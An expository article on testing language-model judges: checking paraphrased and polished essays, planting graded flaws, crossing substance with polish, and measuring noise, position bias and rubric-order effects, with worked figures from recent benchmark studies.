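The tester must discard the polished version because it changes the original's claims. It drops "most of", turns an observation about six summer weekends into a general rule that closures increase takings, and adds a benefit to "the whole town". A careful marker might take marks off for the exaggeration or add some for the firmer reasoning. Since the two versions no longer deserve the same score, a change in the judge's score would not count as a fault.

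### Checking the edited versions

Before anyone edits an essay, a tester can mark phrases that must not change, as Yang and colleagues do with parts of a research paper. In the pupil's paragraph, these might be "six weekends", "most of the shops" and "five minutes". A program can then reject any version that lacks one of them. It would accept the paraphrase and reject the polished version, which lacks "most of the shops". But it cannot catch additions, so it would accept a version that kept all three phrases and also claimed a benefit to the whole town.

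The instructions to the editing model can include similar restrictions. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in contrasting styles, such as confident and cautious. They told it not to change facts, numbers, citations or technical terms, and to keep the length about the same. They also showed it one section at a time so that it could not bring in material from elsewhere in the paper. These precautions did not always work. In an example from the researchers' own paper, the confident version changed a statement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content to say that it "preserves" the content, which turned a requirement into a claim of success.

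Automatic similarity scores are unlikely to detect such a change. These scores typically compare the words of two texts, or convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure how close the lists are. The confident rewrites averaged 0.999 out of 1 on a measure of the second type. Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, found that most of the usual measures largely tracked how much of the text had changed. On all but one of them, an untouched copy of the original scored better than every model's revision. Measures like these can give a low score to a thorough paraphrase and a high score to an edit that deletes the word "not".

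A better test is whether each version implies the other. The edit has added something if the original does not imply the edited version, and has removed something if the edited version does not imply the original. The polished paragraph fails both tests. A good summer for most of the shops does not imply that closures increase takings, and a general rise in takings does not imply that most of the shops had a good summer.

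Software can estimate whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, a program that measures how well one text supports the claims in another. They ran it in both directions and averaged the results. An average can hide a failure in one direction, so it is safer to look at each score separately. The cautious rewrites had the lowest average, 0.895, which rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "clearly". They concluded that the program is sensitive to such words and treated the rewrites as faithful. But "may reduce costs" is a weaker claim than "reduces costs", so the lower score may reflect a real change in meaning.

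Another check is to list the claims in each version and match them. Gusev's method for peer reviews is easy to adapt. A model lists every criticism in a review, with an exact quotation and a one-sentence paraphrase, and a separate run of the model groups the criticisms that make the same point. The listing step works well. In a set of reviews that people had already divided into 1,930 criticisms, the model's quotations overlapped with 96.7% of them. The matching step is less reliable, and missed about a fifth of the true matches as judged by the majority verdict of three other models. An unmatched claim is therefore a reason for a person to check the edit, not proof that it failed. For the polished paragraph, the list would show two new claims, about takings and about the whole town, and the pupil's claim about most of the shops would be unmatched.

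All these checks compare meaning, but two texts can mean the same thing and differ in quality. To compare quality, human readers should see both versions in random order, without knowing which is the original, and decide which deserves the higher mark or whether they are equal. The human check in *Judging a Review by its Cover* was less strict. Three graduate students examined 50 of the study's 4,044 reworded reviews alongside the originals, with two students judging each pair. In 94% of their judgments, the students said both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback. But they also rated how faithful each rewrite was to its original, so they must have known which was which, and they were not asked which review was better. If 6% of all the rewrites were faulty, the test would contain about 240 bad pairs.

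Blind comparison needs several readers per pair, because people disagree about which version is better. Jourdan and colleagues had ten researchers compare revisions of paragraphs from scientific articles. Where two researchers saw the same pair, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55 on which revisions were acceptable but only 0.33 on which they preferred. If 20 readers split 10 to 10, readers in general could still prefer one version by as much as 70 to 30, so an even split does not prove that the versions are equally good.

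The tester should finish these checks before the judge scores anything, because someone who already knows the scores may look harder for faults in the edits that produced an awkward result. The tester should also report how many edits failed and which texts they came from. If tangled essays are the hardest to paraphrase without changing their quality, discarding the failed edits will leave mostly clear essays in the test.

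### When a model writes the paraphrases

An edit written by a language model can pass every check and still mislead the tester, because the model adds its own style to the text. If the score rises, the judge may be responding to that style, and a rewording in another style might not have raised the score.

Several studies have found traces of this style. Abdulhai and colleagues represented each essay's meaning as a point on a map. Students' revisions of their own essays moved the points a little, in various directions, while revisions by models from three companies moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Baumann and colleagues found that rewritten papers became more similar to each other. Gusev found that a detector of AI-written text flagged 39.5% of human reviews that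 a model had polished. At the same threshold, it flagged at most 0.4% of the pre-2023 reviews from any conference or journal. The confound is most worrying when the same model writes the paraphrases and judges them, because it may prefer its own writing.

One remedy is to use several paraphrasers. If the score rises after one model's paraphrases but not after another's, rewording in general is not the cause. If it rises after all of them, the models may share a style, as Abdulhai and colleagues' results suggest. Human paraphrases can help tell whether shared style is the cause, because people's habits vary more and should partly average out. But they are slow and expensive to produce, and the writers have to avoid improving the text.

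An easier remedy is to paraphrase both texts in a pair. If a judge is comparing two pupils' essays, the same model can reword both so that neither has an advantage. If the test uses a single text, the model can write two versions that differ in one feature, and the tester can compare them.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues took this second approach. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the original papers averaged 5.29 out of 10, the confident rewrites 4.74 and the cautious rewrites 4.52. The two rewrites differ by only 0.22 points, so most of the 0.77-point drop from the originals to the cautious rewrites came from the rewriting itself. Without the confident rewrites, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of caution. Style may not explain all of the drop from rewriting, because the instructions also called for removing every mention of an appendix.

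*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this remedy that starts from existing texts. The paper studied reward models, which score answers during training, but the method would suit other judges. To find out whether a judge scores plain and formal language differently, a tester has a model rewrite a formal essay in plain language, then rewrite the plain version back into formal language. The tester compares the judge's scores for the two rewrites and ignores the original.

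To see why this helps, suppose that the score is the sum of two parts: g, which depends on whether the language is plain or formal, and h, which depends on the writer's other habits. Then the two possible comparisons give

plain rewrite − original = g(plain) − g(formal) + h(model) − h(pupil)

plain rewrite − formal rewrite = g(plain) − g(formal).

The model's habits are present in both rewrites, so they cancel out of the second comparison.

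Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by checking whether beginning with a vowel, which should not matter, affected the score. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the openings, it also fixed the typos, although it had been told to change nothing else. The reward model's score for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered it. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6.

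The cancellation assumes that the model leaves the same traces whichever way it rewrites, and that those traces affect the score equally in plain and formal text. The first assumption would fail if the model tidied up the reasoning when simplifying a text but not when making one more formal. The second rewrite needs the same checks as the first, because a claim could be lost at either step.

Some questions should be tested with the model's style left in. A school that wants to know whether pupils gain marks by polishing essays with a chatbot should compare the polished essays with the originals, because pupils would hand in essays that include the chatbot's style. The result would apply to that chatbot's polishing, not to rewording in general.

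## Adding edits that should change the judgment

A judge that gives every essay a 4 would pass a test made up only of surface edits, so a tester also needs edits that make the essays worse. A good judge will score the worse versions lower.

The damaging edits also help in judging the size of a surface edit's effect. A rise of 0.3 points after polishing is minor if removing an essay's evidence lowers its score by 2 points, but serious if that lowers the score by only 0.3.

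Testers usually damage texts rather than improve them, because it is easier to agree that an edit made a text worse. Readers may disagree about whether an extra paragraph helps an essay, but few will think a contradiction improves it.

### Planting a flaw

Four kinds of damage suit most arguments, and each can be mild or severe. Here they are for the essay about closing a high street to cars:

| Edit | Light dose | Heavy dose |
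|---|---|---|
| Remove evidence | The trial lasted one weekend, not six | The trial never happened, and the pupil only predicts its result |
| Insert a contradiction | The car park is "five minutes' walk" away, then "quite a trek" | Most shops made more money during the trial, then most lost money |
| Reverse the conclusion | The last sentence recommends keeping the cars | The first and last sentences both do, though every reason favours closure |
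| Answer a different question | One paragraph argues for cheaper bus fares | The whole essay argues for cheaper bus fares |

Some of these edits can also change the length of the text. If the tester deletes the sentence about the trial, a judge that favors longer text will lower its score, which could be mistaken for a response to the missing evidence. It is safer to replace the sentence with one of similar length that contains no evidence. A contradiction should also replace a sentence rather than be added to the end. For the off-topic version, the tester can use another pupil's essay that earned the same mark on its own question. The writing is then about as good as before, and the only new fault is that it answers a different question. This test works only if the judge is given the original question.

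Doses show how bad a flaw has to be before the judge reacts. If x₀ is the original and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are increasingly damaged copies, the average scores should satisfy

f(x₀) ≥ f(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) ≥ f(x₃),

with a clear drop by the end. A tester who uses only bus-fare essays may conclude that a judge is sensitive when it misses everything subtler. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, built doses into their test of language models as judges. In news summaries averaging 340 characters, they deleted 10 characters at random for the minor version and 50 for the major one, and they shuffled either two sentences or all of them. Fifty missing characters need not be five times as bad as ten. The test relies only on their being worse.

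Planted flaws need as much checking as paraphrases. For *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to put errors into answers. The model sometimes described an error correctly in its notes but left it out of the text, so students compared every edited answer with its original. They sorted the edits into those that were valid, those that were invalid and those that deserved no penalty, and the last group was useful as surface edits.

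### Crossing substance with polish

Testing paraphrases and planted flaws separately leaves out the case that worries teachers and editors most, a weak argument in good prose. To include it, a tester uses a crossed design, writing a sound and a flawed version of each text in both plain and polished prose. The four versions of the sentence about the council's trial might read as follows.

| | Plain | Polished |
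|---|---|---|
| Sound | The council tried this on six weekends last summer, and most of the shops took more money than usual. | During a council trial on six weekends last summer, most of the shops took more money than usual. |
| Flawed | The council could try this on six weekends next summer, and most of the shops would take more money than usual. | During a council trial on six weekends next summer, most of the shops would take more money than usual. |

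The flaw turns a result into a guess, and it changes only a few words in either style. The tester should first polish the sound version and check that its quality is unchanged, then add the same flaw to both styles by hand. A model asked to polish the flawed version might repair the reasoning.

Suppose that a judge scores many essays in all four versions, with these invented averages on a six-point scale:

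| | Plain | Polished | Gain from polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Flawed | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Penalty for the flaw | 0.9 | 0.5 | |

Averaging each effect over the two conditions gives

substance = (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7

polish = (0.4 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.6

and the difference between the two penalties is

0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

Good substance therefore raises this judge's score by 0.7 points on average, and polish raises it by 0.6. Polish also reduces the penalty for the flaw from 0.9 points to 0.5. Statisticians call this 0.4-point difference an interaction, and the tester could measure it only by making the fourth version, which is both polished and flawed. Without that version, the tester would have expected polished flawed essays to score 4.0 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 3.5. They score 3.9, only 0.1 below sound essays in plain prose, so ordinary variation in the scores will often put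 the flawed essay ahead.

Under a rubric for overall quality, some of the 0.6 points for polish may be fair credit for clarity. But a smaller deduction from the polished version for describing a trial that hasn't happened yet is hard to defend under any rubric. Clear prose ought to make that problem easier to see, so a judge that reads for the argument should take off at least as much as it does from the unpolished version.

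Polish could seem to help flawed essays more than sound ones simply because scores have an upper limit. If the top mark were 5 and many of the polished sound essays had reached it, their scores could not rise any further. Starting from essays of middling quality avoids most of this problem. It also helps to repeat the design for each kind of flaw, because polish may disguise missing evidence but not the fact that an essay is on the wrong subject.

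The same test can be used on a judge that compares texts in pairs. The most revealing pair is a sound but plainly written essay and a flawed but polished one. The tester presents the pair in both orders and measures how often the judge chooses the sound essay.

The tester should decide beforehand how much a flaw must lower the score and how much polish may raise it. Showing that the effect of polish stays within that limit takes an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a stated amount, because failing to detect an effect does not establish that there is none.

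### An early benchmark with both kinds of edit

Doddapaneni and colleagues' benchmark, FBI, is now mainly of historical interest, but it put damaging and harmless edits into one collection. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 requests, such as a question about time management or a school mathematics problem, and then made 2,400 edited versions of the answers. Of these, 1,884 were worse than the originals in some specific way. Some edits replaced a fact with its opposite, some removed a fact that the answer needed, and some changed the final result of a problem but left the working intact, much like reversing an essay's conclusion. The other 516 versions deserved no penalty. Some were meant to be worse than the originals but weren't, and the rest were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked a sample of the paraphrases.

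Five language models then judged the answers alone, in pairs or beside a reference answer. On average they missed more than half of the drops in quality, including many plain errors of spelling and grammar. They did better with a reference answer, but most people marking an essay or reviewing a paper do not have one. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found cases in which a judge identified the planted error in its explanation but did not change its score. It is best to record both the score and the explanation, because a tester would count these cases as missed flaws from the scores alone but as successes from the explanations alone.

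FBI either damaged or harmlessly reworded each answer it edited. The benchmark can therefore show that a judge misses flaws, but not whether good prose makes the judge miss more of them.

### Damaging research papers one aspect at a time

A rubric with several criteria allows a more demanding test, since each kind of damage should lower one score in particular. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, tried this on 508 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2024. (This is a different team from the one that reworded abstracts.) OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, made three damaged versions of each paper. One exaggerated the novelty of the work, one removed or hid technical details, and one added typos and disorganised text. GPT-4o then reviewed the papers, marking contribution,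 soundness and presentation from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 1 to 10. The scores changed by these average amounts:

| Damage | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Missing technical details | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorder | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Removing technical details should have lowered the soundness score. Instead it lowered the presentation score, which was the study's only statistically significant drop in a reviewer's score. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mistook a flaw in soundness for one in presentation, and they point to a review that treated vague methods as a presentation problem. This confusion is plausible, but the numbers barely support it, because the average drop rounds to zero, a net loss of fewer than three points across all 508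 papers.

No score in the table moved much. Li and colleagues credit the model with partial robustness because typos and disorder did not affect its scores for contribution and soundness. But they didn't affect its score for presentation either, so the result doesn't show that the model can set messy writing aside when it scores soundness. The limits for calling two scores equivalent were also generous, at half a point on the four-point scales and a full point on the ten-point scale.

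The study does not show why the scores changed so little. GPT-4o may have been a poor reviewer, or the damage may have been slight compared with the length of a paper. The scale may also have been too coarse, if most accepted papers got a 3 and only a serious fault would lower the score to a 2. Testing more severe damage, up to removing the whole methods section, would have helped to separate these explanations.

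Comparing two versions directly can reveal differences that scoring each one separately misses, but the resulting ranking may not match human preferences. In Jourdan and colleagues' study of revised paragraphs, model judges gave five of the six revising models average scores between 4.74 and 4.82. When the judges chose between pairs of revisions, the same five models' preference rates ranged from 51% to 65%. The judges chose Mistral-7B's revisions most often, while the human annotators preferred GPT-4o, which the judges ranked near the bottom of the five.

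In Li and colleagues' other experiment, GPT-4o acted as a meta-reviewer, which reads a paper with its reviews and the authors' reply and gives a final score. Damaging the paper raised that score. When the model had to justify its verdict briefly, the increases were 0.47 for exaggerated novelty, 0.48 for missing details and 0.47 for typos and disorder. These faults are so different that the similar increases more likely came from something the damaged versions had in common, perhaps traces of GPT-4o's own rewriting. A harmless rewrite by the same model would have tested that. The meta-reviewer did lower its score when a favourable recommendation was changed to a strong rejection, by 0.58 points under the same instructions and by 1.65 when it gave only a score. It seems to have relied on the other reviewers' verdicts much more than on the paper.

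### The discernment score

Wang and colleagues wanted one number for how reliably a judge notices damage to a text. Their method, Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation (DHP), is "hierarchical" because it uses edits at the level of characters, words and sentences. The judges scored 100 texts from each of six collections, which covered summaries, story endings, answers to questions and translations. They scored the original and damaged versions separately.

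Comparing the difference between each judge's scores for the original and damaged versions corrects for how strict the judge is. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo both detected damage to the same summaries, but GPT-4 Turbo scored more strictly. Llama 3 gave the originals high scores and the damaged versions moderate ones, while GPT-4 Turbo gave the originals moderate scores and the damaged versions much lower ones.

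For each kind of damage and each criterion, such as fluency or coherence, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the scores of the original texts with those of the damaged versions. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the originals tend to score higher. It returns a p-value, the probability of an advantage at least this large if the damage had no effect on the scores.

The method then combines the p-values, giving more weight to the criteria that the damage should affect. Ten experts chose the criterion that each kind of damage should affect most, and their votes became the weights. If four vote for coherence, one for consistency and five for fluency, the weights w are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The combined value p and the discernment score D are

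p = 1 ÷ Σ (wⱼ ÷ pⱼ)

D = log p ÷ log 0.05.

A D of 1 corresponds to p = 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a D of 2 to p = 0.0025. An invented example shows what the weights do. If the p-values are 0.2 for coherence, 0.5 for consistency and 0.01 for fluency, the judge has reacted mainly on fluency, as the experts expected, and D is 1.32. If the last two p-values are swapped, the judge has lowered the consistency score when the problem is fluency, and D falls to 0.86, below the threshold.

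This would have suited the experiment on research papers, which also tested whether the right score went down. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, Llama3-8B showed this weakness in translation. It detected every kind of damage by the unweighted measure, but its lowest weighted score fell below 1.

Most of the models averaged above 1, and GPT-4 Turbo did best on nearly every task. But on summaries of scientific articles, every model except GPT-4 Turbo had at least one kind of damage for which its D was below 1. Because averages hide such weaknesses, the paper also reports each judge's lowest score, a practice worth copying. The models are now old, so the rankings are dated, but the method is still useful.

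D has two weaknesses as a measure of sensitivity. First, it reflects how sure we can be that the scores fell, not how far they fell. A judge that takes off a tenth of a point every time can get a high D, and so can almost any judge if the tester adds enough texts. Testers should therefore report the average drop in score alongside D. Second, all the edits in DHP do damage, so a judge that lowered its score after any change would also get a high D.

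### Choosing between two real pieces of work

A test with planted flaws has a known right answer, but the flaws may be easier to spot than the differences between two unaltered pieces of writing. The alternative is to collect pairs that experts have already judged. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers experienced in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

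Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The models ranged from about 41% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, improving from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on other kinds of task, were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the best model and the researchers is more reliable, although the researchers had the advantage of discussing the proposals with a colleague.

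The low scores could be due to the labels as well as the models. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements one of them had misread a proposal, but in 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work elsewhere, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. A model that disagrees with such a label hasn't necessarily missed a flaw. *TASTE* also conflicts with *LigBench* (2026), which reports strong agreement between a model and PhD-level AI researchers on 100 random pairs of research ideas, especially on the ideas' contribution. The two benchmarks use different proposals and different experts, and nobody has run the same judge on both under the same conditions.

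Some of the models' errors on *TASTE* look like faults in judging. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well it did so, but the models often did. When both proposals answered the same question, the models relied on that question in 42% of their explanations, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs with a shared question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs.

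Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the two proposals in a pair, without editing either, changed the probability a model gave to the same proposal being better by up to 25 percentage points.

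## Measuring how much the judge varies without any edit

If a tester had polished one of the *TASTE* proposals and also swapped the order of the pair, the effect of the swap could have looked like an effect of the polish. So before testing any edit, the tester should measure how much the judge's verdicts change when the texts stay the same.

| Keep the texts the same and | Record |
|---|---|
| Repeat the identical request | How often and how far the score changes |
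| Swap the order of two texts in a comparison | How often the verdict changes, and which position gains |
| Reword the instructions | How often and how far the score changes |
| Reorder the rubric | How often and how far the score changes |

Only repeating the identical request measures the noise floor. The other checks change the request, so the tester should also grade each changed request more than once, or random variation will look like an effect of the new wording or order. In a test of surface edits, the original and edited texts get the same instructions and rubric, so any quirk in the instructions or rubric affects both scores and partly cancels out. Rewording and reordering show whether the result would hold if the judge were set up a little differently.

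### Grading the same text again

Suppose a judge scores the high-street essay ten times and gives it one 3, seven 4s and two 5s. The scores differ in 23 of the 45 possible pairs of gradings. A tester who had the judge grade the essay once before polishing it and once after would therefore have about a 50% chance of seeing a different score, even if the polish had no effect.

One essay is not enough to measure how much a judge varies, because a judge can be much steadier on some texts than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on ten of the pairs, but on one reasoning question its most common verdict came up only 44% of the time. Yagubyan chose answers that were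 close in quality, so most pairs of essays would probably give steadier results. The 13.6% also includes some position bias, because the order of the answers varied at random between repeats.

Yagubyan calls this figure a flip rate, but it is lower than the rate at which two gradings disagree. If a judge prefers essay A in 80% of gradings and essay B in 20%, Yagubyan's measure is 20%, while two gradings disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Flip rates from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

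The number of times to repeat each judgment depends on the purpose. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-vote verdict 95% of the time, and 15 for the least steady pairs. Estimating a judge's average flip rate takes fewer repeats per text if there are many texts.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, choosing each from a list of possibilities with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a piece other than the most likely one. If a judge gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, at a temperature of 1 it will answer "5" four times in ten. At a temperature of 0 it should answer "4" every time.

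A temperature of 0 reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Yagubyan suggests that the rest comes from how providers' computers batch requests and round numbers, which can differ slightly between requests. A tiny difference can change the score when two scores are almost equally likely. Some models don't support a temperature of 0. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), which ran 25 judges, had to use the provider's default temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 for this reason.

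The software used to run the judge also affects how much its ratings vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. When rating the coherence of news summaries, Haiku gave the same rating to a repeated request 99.8% of the time when run directly, but only 68.4% of the time through the harness.

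The program that extracts the verdict from the judge's reply can also add variation. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first answer, and it did not count how often this happened. A judge that often replied in the wrong format would therefore have seemed to favour A.

### Why a repeatable judge can still be biased

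If a judge always picks whichever essay comes first, repeating the request will give the same verdict every time, so the tester has to swap the essays to detect the bias.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found judges close to this extreme. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments, mostly comparisons of chatbot answers, from 21 models by nine providers. For 16 of the models, they measured both repeatability and position bias, defined as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, but also the highest position bias, 0.192, which means one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

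This measure of bias can miss many changed verdicts. Suppose that a judge never declares a tie. Let a be the share of pairs in which it picks the first text in both orders, and b the share in which it picks the second text in both orders. In all other pairs it sticks to the same text, so each position wins once. Then

first position's share of wins = a + (1 − a − b) ÷ 2 = 0.5 + (a − b) ÷ 2

position bias = |a − b| ÷ 2

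flip rate after a swap = a + b.

A bias of 0.192 means that at least 38% of the verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. But a bias near 0 doesn't mean that few verdicts flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of only 0.047 on the MT-Bench answers, yet swapping the order changed 12.7% of its verdicts. A tester should report both the bias and the flip rate, and compare the flip rate after a swap with the flip rate when the order stays the same.

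Harder comparisons usually made the judges less consistent. The median flip rate after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, to 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. A noise floor from someone else's benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for one measured on the texts in the test.

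A majority vote over repeated gradings doesn't remove a bias, because each vote contains the same error. Yang, Hou and Yang tested majority voting with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

Norman and colleagues warn in their audit that raw agreement with people is misleading, because judges with 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the gap between 0.78 and 0.48, since the 85% leaves out pairs that people called ties and kappa appears to include them.

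The audit also found almost no correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's choice (below 0.011 for every judge). This is puzzling because Bellibatlu and colleagues report that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable MT-Bench comparisons. A judge that usually agrees with people should therefore show some correlation, even if length itself doesn't influence it. Until the near-zero figures are explained, they are weak evidence that padding an answer no longer sways judges.

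### Rewording the instructions

*JudgeSense* tests whether rewording a request changes a judge's verdict. In one pair of instructions, for example, the judge decides whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate". The benchmark has 880 items, and each judge grades every item twice with each wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues then take the judge's agreement across the two wordings and subtract its agreement with itself under the same wording. A negative result means rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does.

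| Task | Judges counted | Average change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | −18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 24 | −5.7 |
| Choose the better of two answers | 20 | −4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 24 | −3.4 |

Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and related models may share the same weakness. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect larger than two percentage points only for coherence and truth. Coherence, the task most like marking an essay, had by far the largest effect, partly because its five-point scale has more boundaries for a score to cross. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point.

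The table leaves out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. This is because subtracting one agreement rate from another makes an erratic judge look stable. Let pₖ and qₖ be the probabilities that a judge gives verdict k under the two wordings. Two independent gradings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ if the wordings differ, and with probability Σ pₖ² or Σ qₖ² if they are the same. The expected difference is

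Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

Suppose that a rewording raises the share of essays that pass from 50% to 60%. If the judge is perfectly repeatable and the rewording changes its verdict on a tenth of the essays, agreement drops by 0.10. If every verdict is instead random, with a 50% chance of a pass under the original wording and 60% under the new one, agreement drops by only ½(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.01, a tenth as much for the same rise in the pass rate.

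When Haiku ran through the agent harness, rewording appeared to lower its self-agreement on coherence by 12.4 points instead of 20.6, even though Haiku agreed with itself much less often under both the same and different wordings. Subtracting flip rates can hide a surface edit's effect in the same way, so a tester should also compare the average scores.

*JudgeSense* includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its paired instructions call for the same judgment. The researchers withdrew an earlier version after reviewers found serious faults. In that version, the correct answer always came first in comparisons, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. One instruction also reversed the meaning of the answer, which made every judge look less consistent than it was.

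### Reordering the rubric

The order in which a rubric lists its score levels can affect the scores a judge gives, even when it scores one essay at a time. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, judges scored chatbot answers with the usual list of levels from 1 to 5 and again with the list reversed. The reversal changed 20 to 24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the set of answers, and 32 to 46% of the scores from the smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with the letters E to A changed 18 to 20% of GPT-4o's scores.

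Reversing the rubric changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's individual scores. The study used a temperature of 0 but did not measure how many scores would have changed on a simple repeat, so some of these changes may be noise. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores barely moved, and on one collection it rose from 0.57 to 0.58, so someone checking only agreement with human graders would not have noticed the changes.

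Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, isolated the effect of order more cleanly. Six open-weight judges scored each text with ten orderings of the rubric, arranged so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Without bias, a judge would pick each of the five positions 20% of the time. When rating news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite bias, picking the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%. Changing the temperature did not remove the bias, and telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

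The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a judge scored several criteria in one request, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale, with the largest change coming from Qwen3.5-9B. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. If an essay judge scores evidence, organisation and grammar together, moving "evidence" within the list could change the evidence score more than a light polish of the essay would.

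### RAND's test on student essays

The Judge Reliability Harness, which the research organisation RAND published in March 2026, includes both surface edits and repeated identical texts. Dev and colleagues used it on ten argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, taken from the PERSUADE collection. GPT-4o mini edited the essays, and Gemini 3 Pro and human reviewers checked the edits. Four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) then scored the essays from 1 to 6. The results are the percentage of scores that exactly matched the expected score.

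| What the judges scored | Average match | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 20–70% |
| First white-space change | 35% | 20–50% |
| Second white-space change | 52.5% | 50–60% |
| Third white-space change | 40% | 40% for all |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 50–70% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 20–60% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 30–60% |

Judges also scored new essays that a model had written to fit each level of the rubric, and matched the intended score 68% of the time.

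On the essays, the judges did just as badly on identical copies as on copies with layout changes. The average for the three white-space changes is 42.5%, slightly better than the 37.5% for identical copies. The essay results therefore don't support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes.

The samples are also tiny. With ten essays, a single score changes a judge's result by ten percentage points, and a judge that matches four out of ten has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 69%. Averaging the four judges reduces this uncertainty less than averaging four independent samples would, because they all scored versions of the same essays.

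The larger problem is that the harness compares each score with a label, when a test of invariance should compare it with the same judge's score for the original. If an essay is labelled 4, a judge that gives it a 3 both with and without added blank lines is invariant but fails both times. A judge that gives the original a 3 and the reformatted copy a 4 passes the layout test, even though its score changed.

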